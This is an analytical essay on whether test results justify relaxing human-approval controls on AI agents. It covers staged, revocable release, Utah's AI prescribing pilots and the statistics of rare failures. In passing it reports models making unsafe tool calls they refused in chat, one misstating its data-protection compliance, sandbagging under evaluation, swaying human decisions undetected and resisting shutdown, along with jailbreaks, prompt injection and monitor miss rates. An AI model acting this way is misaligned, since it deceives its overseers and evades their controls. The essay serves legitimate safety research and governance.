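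Yu and colleagues warn that they designed the scenarios as stress tests, so the rates are higher than in routine use. The 85% figure is therefore not a forecast of routine behavior. But pressure does not explain all the failures, because Llama broke the rules far more often on baseline requests than in emergencies. The experiment also covers only one type of task and two models that were far from the frontier in 2026.

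Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) later tested more models with a stricter comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how often it made an unsafe tool call on the matching request with tools. Across five open models, the rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Adding explicit safety reminders to a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. However, the requests with tools named particular tools, so their wording may account for part of the gap between chat and tool use.

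*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same split in six more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it queried and exported data it was not allowed to use. Most of the paper's scenarios used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. In most subject areas, the paper also counted any call to a data tool as a violation, so a model failed if it looked up records and then declined to reveal them.

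Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the models with and without software that blocked forbidden calls, and the models attempted such calls about equally often either way. A developer could therefore see very few harmful outcomes because a control is working, and take this as evidence that the control is unnecessary. To justify removing it, the developer has to count blocked attempts as well as completed ones.

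### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues attribute the evaluation gap between test results and real use to three limitations, including that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can use a shortcut to find the right multiple-choice answer, and in some experiments models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere.

Even a well-designed benchmark may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models' benchmark scores hardly changed, but the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.

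Testers also cannot foresee every way a system might fail. Users have got round safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high when testers look for weaknesses and find none, especially if they had little time or access.

These findings support the sceptics' premises, but Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act on thin evidence, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

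### Incomplete tests in other fields

Cars, aircraft and medicines also go into use after tests that cover only a fraction of the situations they may face. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young reply that a few tests can show that a car is safe because it will behave much the same way in many other situations, but that nobody can assume this of an agent because its behaviour is far more varied.

Barrett and colleagues add that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never depend on product tests alone. Engineers also need evidence about the design, the developer's procedures and how the developer controls changes, since results for one version may not hold for the next. Where a failure could cause severe harm, they typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion, which black-box testing cannot show.

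Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws a more favourable lesson from medicine. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine kept drug trials but began to require that they be large enough to support the claims made for a drug. Kaur argues that a clean test result is good evidence about common failures, and can even outweigh a single observed failure, but is nearly worthless as evidence about very rare ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) likewise proposes certificates that bound a system's failure probability, but only for a defined range of inputs, with a check during use to flag inputs outside that range.

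This reply shows that tests can sometimes justify relaxing a control. A large, varied test can show that the clean-up agent seldom deletes needed files in folders like those tested, which may be enough to let it tidy such folders unprompted. But the sceptics are right that the same test provides little evidence about rare disasters or about kinds of folders it didn't include.

### When people ignore the existing control

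Keeping a control that people ignore is also risky, and doubts about tests are no reason to trust reviewers. Those in Anthropic's August study approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Barrett and colleagues themselves list alert fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust in automation among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight, and they cite DeepMind's finding that models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

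This reply works best when one control replaces another and both face the same test. It does not help a developer that wants to give an agent new tools, because past careless approvals are not evidence of what the agent will do with those tools. Sceptics can also argue that the developer could instead improve the prompts or restrict the agent's access.

### Small and reversible changes

Barnett and Thiergart were writing about catastrophes, and much of their argument is weaker when the worst outcome is mild. Suppose the clean-up agent has no network access and works only on folders with a complete backup that it cannot change. The developer can then drop the approval prompt without knowing exactly how often the agent errs, because the user can restore any file it deletes. The backup and the limits on the agent's access justify this change far more than the test results do.

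A control can be easy to restore even when the harm from relaxing it is permanent. A developer can bring back an approval prompt in minutes, but cannot recall a leaked customer list or a message the agent has already sent. If the agent can cause irreversible harm, the developer needs evidence about the agent before relaxing the control, however small the change looks.

### How heavy the burden of proof becomes

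None of these sceptics asks for a permanent ban on relaxing controls. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to set conservative limits and keep to them "until a stronger and principled safety case can be made". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want agents tested in realistic situations. Both demands raise the burden of proof, and it makes sense for that burden to grow with the possible harm.

For the most severe harms, this may amount to a ban for now. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear, even in principle, how to verify the tendencies that govern an autonomous system's behaviour. They also admit they have no adequate answer to what should replace tests.

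Developers can meet the burden of proof for lesser harms, but doing so is harder than it looks because doubts about each step of an argument add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of an argument with seven parts that must all hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part.

If the developer of the clean-up agent is 95% confident in each of the four factual steps behind dropping the prompt, and the steps are independent, it can be only about 81% confident in all four. More test runs would improve only the estimate of the failure rate under test conditions. Restricting the agent to folders like those in the test would make the results a better guide to real use, and making every deletion recoverable would make the estimate of harm more reliable.

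## The case for staged release under revocable thresholds

Developers can usually drop a control for some users before dropping it for everyone. The developer of the clean-up agent could drop the approval prompt for 100 users, check every deletion for a month, and then decide whether to include more people. The test result would then have to justify only this limited trial. The trial would also provide evidence from real folders, which no test before release can supply.

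OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and keep the ability to pause or roll back. The company had recently paused internal access to one of its models after failures that its tests had missed.

### Permission without proof

A threshold is a governance criterion when it is treated as a rule, such as "We will drop the prompt if the agent deletes a needed file in at most 2 of 1,000 test runs." Such a rule may be sensible or reckless, but no evidence can make it true. It differs from a factual claim such as "The agent deletes a needed file in fewer than 1 in 500 clean-ups," which evidence can make more or less likely.

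Driving licences work in much the same way. A learner who passes a short driving test may drive alone, even though the test doesn't prove that they will never crash. The authorities can take the licence away later.

The distinction matters most when something looks wrong. Under a governance criterion, a suspicious pattern of deletions is reason enough to restore the prompt. If a passed test counted as proof of safety, anyone seeking to restore it would first have to refute the test result. The distinction also explains how two firms can agree on the evidence and still choose different thresholds. A firm that stores holiday photos may accept a failure rate that a firm storing court records would not.

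### Risk thresholds and safety cases

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways for companies to set such limits for the most capable models. Risk thresholds limit the harm itself, while capability thresholds name an ability that would make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Companies that had set thresholds by 2024 had defined them by capability. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but estimates of risk are unreliable. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

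The developer of the clean-up agent can likewise start from a tolerable harm and work back to something it can test. Suppose it will accept at most five permanent file losses a month and, as before, one bad deletion in ten is permanent. The highest acceptable failure rate is then:

tolerated losses ÷ (clean-ups × share of bad deletions that are permanent)

For a full release with 200,000 clean-ups a month, the limit is 5 ÷ (200,000 × 0.1), or 0.025%. The agent's test result of 0.2% is eight times that. If the first stage has 100 users who run 20 clean-ups each, the total is only 2,000 and the limit rises to 2.5%. Even if the agent did ten times worse in real use than in the test, its rate would be 2%, which is within the first-stage limit.

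A limit on total losses, however, does little to protect each user. At a failure rate of 2.5%, each of the 100 users would have about a 5% chance of losing a file for good that month. The developer therefore needs a second limit on the risk to any one person. Without one, early users will bear risks that the developer would never impose on everybody.

A safety case is an argument that a system meets such a limit. It divides a claim about a stated use into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that connect them. Someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

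The 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases showed that doubts about the parts of an argument add up, which favours releasing an agent in small steps. A claim about one version of an agent, 100 known users and a single month needs fewer assumptions than a claim about deployment in general. The developer can also use the remaining assumptions as triggers for restoring controls. If the argument relies on nine in ten users having backups, the developer can measure that share and restore the prompt when the share falls below that level.

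### What a revocable threshold contains

A revocable threshold needs a tolerated risk stated in countable units, such as lost files or dollars. It also needs a test, a measure and a pass mark, all chosen before the results are known. Otherwise the developer can pick whichever measure the agent passes.

The scope has to cover the model version, the tools, the users and the length of the task. Good results on ten-minute jobs, for example, are weak grounds for letting an agent work unattended overnight.

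A named person should decide whether to relax the control and answer for the result. Restoring it should be easier. For example, any supervisor on duty might be able to restore the control, while only the named person can relax it again.

An expiry date shifts the burden of argument to those who want to keep a control relaxed. The old control returns unless they make a fresh case for continuing, whereas without an expiry date the relaxation lasts until somebody objects. The triggers for revocation should be events that people can observe, each with a deadline for acting on it.

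The following example is for an online shop whose staff currently approve every refund an AI agent proposes. The shop expects about 100 small refunds a day, averaging $20. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may issue refunds of up to $40 without approval, and no more than $3,000 in total a day. The payment system enforces both limits. |
| Tolerated risk | Wrongful refunds cost at most $1,800 a month, about 3% of the expected total. |
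| Required evidence | The agent wrongly pays at most 1% of 2,000 past requests that it has not seen before. Two employees have independently decided the right answer to each. |
| Scope | The current model version and instructions; read access to orders and use of the refund tool; customers with accounts at least 90 days old; conversations of up to 20 messages. |
| Decider | The head of payments grants or renews the permission. Any fraud supervisor can suspend it alone. |
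| Monitoring | Each morning, staff check a random 10% of the previous day's refunds and every refund that led to a complaint. |
| Expiry | Staff approval returns after 90 days unless the head of payments renews the permission on new evidence. |
| Triggers | Staff approval returns within an hour if the agent reveals another customer's data, if staff find nine or more wrongful refunds in four weeks of samples, if the daily checks stop, or if anybody changes the model, tools or instructions. |

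The pass mark of 1% is stricter than the tolerated 3%, which leaves some room for real requests to be harder than past ones. Four weeks of samples contain about 280 refunds, so nine wrongful ones would be a rate of just over 3%. A trigger of one wrongful refund would restore staff approval most months even if the agent performed as well as it did in the test.

The spending limits protect the shop even if the test result is badly wrong. If a fraudster found a way to make every refund wrongful, the next morning's check should reveal it, and the loss would be at most two days' refunds, or $6,000. If the checks failed completely and nobody noticed, the daily limit and the expiry date would still cap the loss at $270,000. The limits don't cap the harm from leaked customer data, so a single leak is enough to bring back staff approval.

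### Utah's acne pilot

Utah offers a working example. Its Office of AI Policy and an industry's regulator can together temporarily suspend a state rule for one company to find out whether the rule should change. On 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from approved treatment plans. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. "Hard stops" force it to block or hand over certain cases, including those of patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

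The company described three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reported:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly; a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
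| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a handover | Until the pilot ends |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state describes weekly reviews followed by monthly samples. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state also requires that the AI miss no hard stops.

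The pilot has most of the parts of a revocable threshold. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its proposal and requires the written consent of all parties for any change. The agreement lasts 12 months and expressly does not endorse the technology. The office can end it at any time and for any reason, without first proving that the AI is unsafe.

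The tolerated risk is harder to identify. A 95% agreement rate permits 5 disagreements in 100 cases, but a disagreement could be over the strength of a cream or involve a dangerous misdiagnosis. The separate requirements for hard stops and adverse events cover some of the worst errors. Still, the pass mark for agreement doesn't determine how many patients may receive an unsuitable treatment.

Nolla also expected to meet this pass mark. The company says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, and its medical adviser Zaid Fadul told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The first stage therefore mainly checks whether that performance holds among paying patients, and a group of 100 can reveal only fairly common problems.

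### What would stop or reverse each stage

In the first stage, agreement below 95%, a missed hard stop or a serious adverse event blocks the move to the second. Physicians must approve every prescription at this stage, so high agreement could also mean that they have started approving cases out of habit, as reviewers of agents' code appear to do. The state could test for this by adding a few plainly unsuitable prescriptions to the queue. If the physicians approved them, the agreement rate would be worthless as evidence and the stage should start again.

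Four weeks is also a short time to judge an acne treatment, since many take two months or more to work. So the first decision to advance depends almost entirely on physicians' opinions of the prescriptions. By the end of the second stage, at least 12 weeks after the launch, the state could also require evidence that the first patients' skin had improved.

From the second stage onwards, the AI prescribes before a physician reviews the case. If a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event then occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, the AI can no longer prescribe on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. An unsuitable prescription that causes no immediate harm may go unnoticed for up to a week.

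A gradual decline is the main worry in the third stage, when physicians review only about one prescription in ten. If ten patients received unsuitable prescriptions in a month and none complained, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. A suitable trigger might return the pilot to full review if agreement fell below 95% in two successive monthly samples, or if any sample contained a missed hard stop.

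### Lessons from Utah's earlier pilots

Utah had already run this kind of scheme with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Doctronic listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gave no figure. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

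Doctronic's early results show why the measure must be defined as precisely as the pass mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals in the first five months. After a second physician reviewed the remaining cases, at least one physician had found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. Against a pass mark of 95%, the AI would fail on the first measure and pass on the second. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state started an independent review.

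The state has since made the Doctronic criterion stricter. The pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so blood-pressure renewals could have counted towards advancing antidepressants. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the state has removed two drugs from the list.

The same pilot drew the first serious demand for a reversal in April 2026, when 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it immediately. The state declined because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason was sound in the first stage, but it would not apply in a later stage, when physicians no longer review every renewal. Whether the state would then act on such a request would depend on the institutions involved,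 however the thresholds were worded.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach, but it doesn't protect the first people affected. For some harms, even one case is too many. If an agent could shut down a hospital's network, the requirement for human approval might return only after the agent had done so.

Advocates can limit staged release to uses where a developer, its users and bystanders can tolerate the failures. Utah's office applies a version of this rule and is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. So far it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot.

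Developers can also make some actions easier to reverse. The clean-up agent could move files to a bin that empties after 30 days, and the shop could hold each refund for a day before sending the money. A delay helps only if somebody checks the agent's actions during it and reverses any harmful ones before the damage is permanent.

A company can lose the ability to restore a control. Suppose the acne pilot grows to 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician needs five minutes to review each one. Returning to full review would take about 83 hours of physicians' time a week. If the company no longer had those physicians, it would have to stop prescribing or prescribe without full review. The shop would face the same problem if it had dismissed the staff who used to approve refunds. A threshold is therefore credible only if the developer names the people who would take the work back and keeps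 paying for their availability.

### Users who arrive later

Early users may be easier cases than later ones. The first patients in the acne pilot are adults who chose to pay for an app and were willing to let AI prescribe for them. Fadul hopes to eventually treat patients as young as 13. Teenagers may answer the questionnaire differently or use the creams less carefully, and no one could detect this from the results for adults. Similarly, a shop's first customers may be honest, but dishonest ones may follow once word spreads that its agent pays out easily.

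The best reply is to choose the users for each stage deliberately. A developer can include difficult cases early, while people still check every action, and report results separately for each group. Doctronic, for example, keeps a separate count for each group of medicines. Any new kind of user should begin at the first stage, however well the agent has done with others. Under Nolla's agreement, an extension to teenagers would at least require a signed amendment.

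This slows expansion, and some groups will be too small to provide much evidence. The developer can keep the old control for those groups and relax it for the rest.

### Failures that monitoring misses

Each step of a staged release depends on what monitoring found in the previous one, and monitoring can miss a great deal. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A patient who reacted badly to a medicine might have gone to another doctor without telling the company or the Office. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses by deliberately trying to mislead the system, which ordinary patients would seldom do. Well-resourced AI companies also have trouble with monitoring. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported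 gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Sceptics can fairly say that staged release moves the evaluation gap from testing to monitoring. The developer now has to trust that it will notice failures, and a month with no detected failures may show only that it was monitoring the wrong things.

However, developers can test a monitoring system more directly than an agent's behaviour in every future situation. The shop can plant 50 wrongful refunds among the genuine ones and count how many its staff find. If they find 40, the number of unplanted wrongful refunds is probably about a quarter higher than the number of those found, provided the planted ones are no easier to spot. Utah could ask Nolla to contact a random sample of patients instead of waiting for complaints.

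Such checks still cover only failures that somebody has thought to plant or ask about. Advocates of staged release therefore need the limits that work even when nobody detects a failure, such as the spending cap and the expiry date, especially where failures are hardest to see. If an agent can cause severe harm that would stay hidden longer than a stage lasts, the developer has no good reason to move to the next stage.

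## What a low number of failures shows statistically

When a test or a month of monitoring finds no failures, the number of independent trials mainly determines how low a failure rate a developer can infer.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose the clean-up agent deletes a needed file with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. It gets through one run safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails in 1% of runs would get through a 100-run test without a failure 37% of the time.

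To find the upper confidence bound, we look for the failure rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is 0.3%, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

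If 20 developers each tested an agent whose true failure rate was at the bound, about one would see no failures. A developer therefore can't use the rule if it repeats the test until it sees no failures.

Each failure raises the bound, so the 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two. The clean-up agent's 2 failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.63%, about three times the observed rate. In the earlier example with 200,000 clean-ups a month, the developer would expect 40 permanent losses, but the true figure could be as high as 126.

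Drug regulators' guidance calls for the same rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in a medicine's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In Utah's acne pilot, 100 patients without a serious reaction would give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such reactions, and 500 would give 0.6%. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance among the first 500.

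These figures hold only if somebody notices every reaction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. If a check catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

### Repeated runs and new scenarios

None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts against Anthropic's models in auto mode succeeded, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. This assumes the attempts were independent, but the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test has only about 72 independent results and the bound is about 4%.

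Suppose that 1 in 50 of the attacks that criminals might devise always works against the agent, and the rest never do. A test of 72 randomly chosen attacks has a 23% chance of including none that work, however often the testers repeat each one. If every attempt instead had its own independent 2% chance of success, the chance that 720 attempts, ten at each attack, would all fail would be about 1 in 2 million.

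Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always agree. With *k* runs per scenario, the test is worth roughly this many independent trials:

total runs ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

For the injection test, the bound depends on *ρ* as follows:

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound |
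|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

A test without failures cannot show which row applies, because every run ended the same way. The 0.4% bound holds for the average success rate across those 72 scenarios. For attacks that the testers did not write, 4% is the safer figure, but even that assumes the 72 are a fair sample of such attacks. If one team wrote them all using a few techniques, there may be fewer than 72 independent results.

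Research on chat models suggests that failures can cluster heavily on particular wordings of a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests and had another model rephrase each one 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but for one rewording the chance was 19%. Ten runs of the original question without a harmful answer would have provided almost no evidence about the reworded one.

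Repeated runs are still useful for finding rare failures within a scenario. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when they sampled one answer per request. When they sampled 10,000, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B when each model gave few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

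A developer that can do 720 runs and is worried about unfamiliar attacks will learn more from 720 different scenarios than from 72 scenarios each repeated ten times. Repetition makes more sense when the deployed agent will keep facing the same few situations.

### An interval around nine misses

Anthropic's classifier missed about 9 of the 52 real overreaching actions in its March test, or 17%. A 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the sample is small because, for each example, Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to capture and label it.

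This interval is wide enough to affect the decision. At a miss rate of 17%, dangerous attempts could rise to about five times their current number before auto mode missed as many as the average tester in the August study. The limit would be more than nine times at a miss rate of 9% and less than three times at 30%. Auto mode does much better than the testers anywhere in the interval, but a careful user who misses 20% of dangerous actions cannot tell from this sample whether auto mode would be an improvement.

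A larger sample collected in the same way would narrow the interval, but would still leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### How small rates add up

The chance of at least one failure in *N* independent actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 actions on average, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 actions, 10% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. The expected number of failures in 10,000 actions is one, but some deployments of that size will have none and others will have several.

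By the same formula, a test with no failures is weak evidence that a large deployment will also have none. If the true failure rate is at the upper bound, a deployment with as many actions as the test had trials has a 95% chance of at least one failure. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure is below 5%, a developer would need about 58 failure-free trials for every action in the deployment. Few developers could meet this standard, so it makes sense only for failures that are intolerable even once.

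For the same average failure rate, correlation between failures makes any failure less likely but concentrates the harm when failures occur. Suppose 100 users each have the agent perform 100 actions. The agent fails at every action for 1 user in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual way of storing files, and never fails for anyone else. The average failure rate is 1 in 10,000 actions and the expected number of failures is one, just as if failures were independent with that rate. However, the chance of any failure is about 1% instead of 63%, and an affected user suffers 100 failures.

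Copies of an agent also share a model, so one unusual condition can affect many users at once. If a popular web page contains a prompt injection that works on the model, every copy that reads the page may fail on the same day, and a developer that planned for one failure a month could have to handle twelve in an afternoon.

### Averages that hide severe failures

A failure rate counts a lost scratch file and a wiped drive as one failure each. Suppose the clean-up agent failed twice in 1,000 runs and each failure cost the user $20. The average loss in the test was then 4 cents per run. No drives were wiped in the test, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. If a wiped drive costs $5,000, such failures could add as much as $15 to the average loss per run, which is 375 times the average observed in the test.

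The agent probably wipes drives far less often than the upper bound from the test, but the test can't show this. A developer should therefore set a separate bound for each class of harm. For the worst classes, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical, and it is easier to restrict the agent to the part of the drive it needs.

### Why a bound applies only to the cases tested

All of these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that arise in deployment. The clean-up agent's bound of 0.63% applies to folders like the 50 its developer built, and does not account for the possibility that real users' folders are messier.

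Auto mode's miss rates show how much the choice of test cases matters. The classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions and 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate on those fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The classifier also changed between tests, so the figures are not cleanly comparable, and none of them is an overall miss rate for auto mode.

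Conditions that the test almost never included can also be common in real use, as with the customer who shared every folder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about jailbreaks, which can turn a rare failure into a common one. More runs of the original test would narrow the interval around the failure rate under test conditions, which can differ from the rate in real use.

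### Lessons from aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers encountered the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

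Fixing each fault as it appears still leaves the rare ones, because faults that cause frequent failures appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from testing a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times that average, so each gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. The paper also cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

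According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion more, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

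Adding a backup system may not solve this problem, because both systems may fail on the same inputs. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million runs. But Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot verify independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by the other more likely. The same applies to an agent and its monitor. If the clean-up agent errs mostly in confusing folders, those folders may also confuse the monitor, causing it to miss far more errors than the 10% it missed in its own test.

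Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they do no worse. This figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also found that some claims about deaths and injuries would require hundreds of billions of miles, so test driving could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

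RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that waiting also has a downside. Driverless cars might become as safe as human drivers sooner if they are allowed on the roads earlier, which could save more lives overall. But a public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry.

Agents are easier to test than cars because developers can run many copies at once. If a clean-up takes two minutes, 100 copies could complete 30,000 runs in ten hours. If none failed, those runs would support a bound of 1 in 10,000, provided the developer can build enough different folders. A bound of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a failure, which would cost $300 million at an assumed 10 cents each.

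In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and noted that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. The weak point was now whether testers could trust the simulated environment and the program that judged the results. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Where evidence falls short of a requirement, they preferred an open decision about acceptable risk to a technical claim that went beyond the evidence.

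### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

The rule of three uses only the fact that each run passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses more information by measuring each query's probability of producing a failure, called its elicitation probability. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request almost every time but still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of answering it.

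The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability and extrapolates from the riskiest. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assumes that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. It fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

In a hypothetical example, the riskiest 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. The line then predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can thus provide evidence of a problem that it was too small to include.

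Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error for a developer that wants to relax a control, and the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

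Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They caution that such answers may not reflect how a model responds to open-ended prompts.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that attackers do not adapt. They are also sensitive to which queries happen to be among the top ten. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took far more computation. The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in queries, but a popular agent may perform millions of times as many actions as its developer tested.

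Several groups have since made rare failures easier to measure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their method matched direct estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among reworded requests they had held back.

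*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by training a modified copy of the model. For the rarest group of events, those below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. The tests used small models and mostly simple events whose true probabilities could be checked. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of its sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

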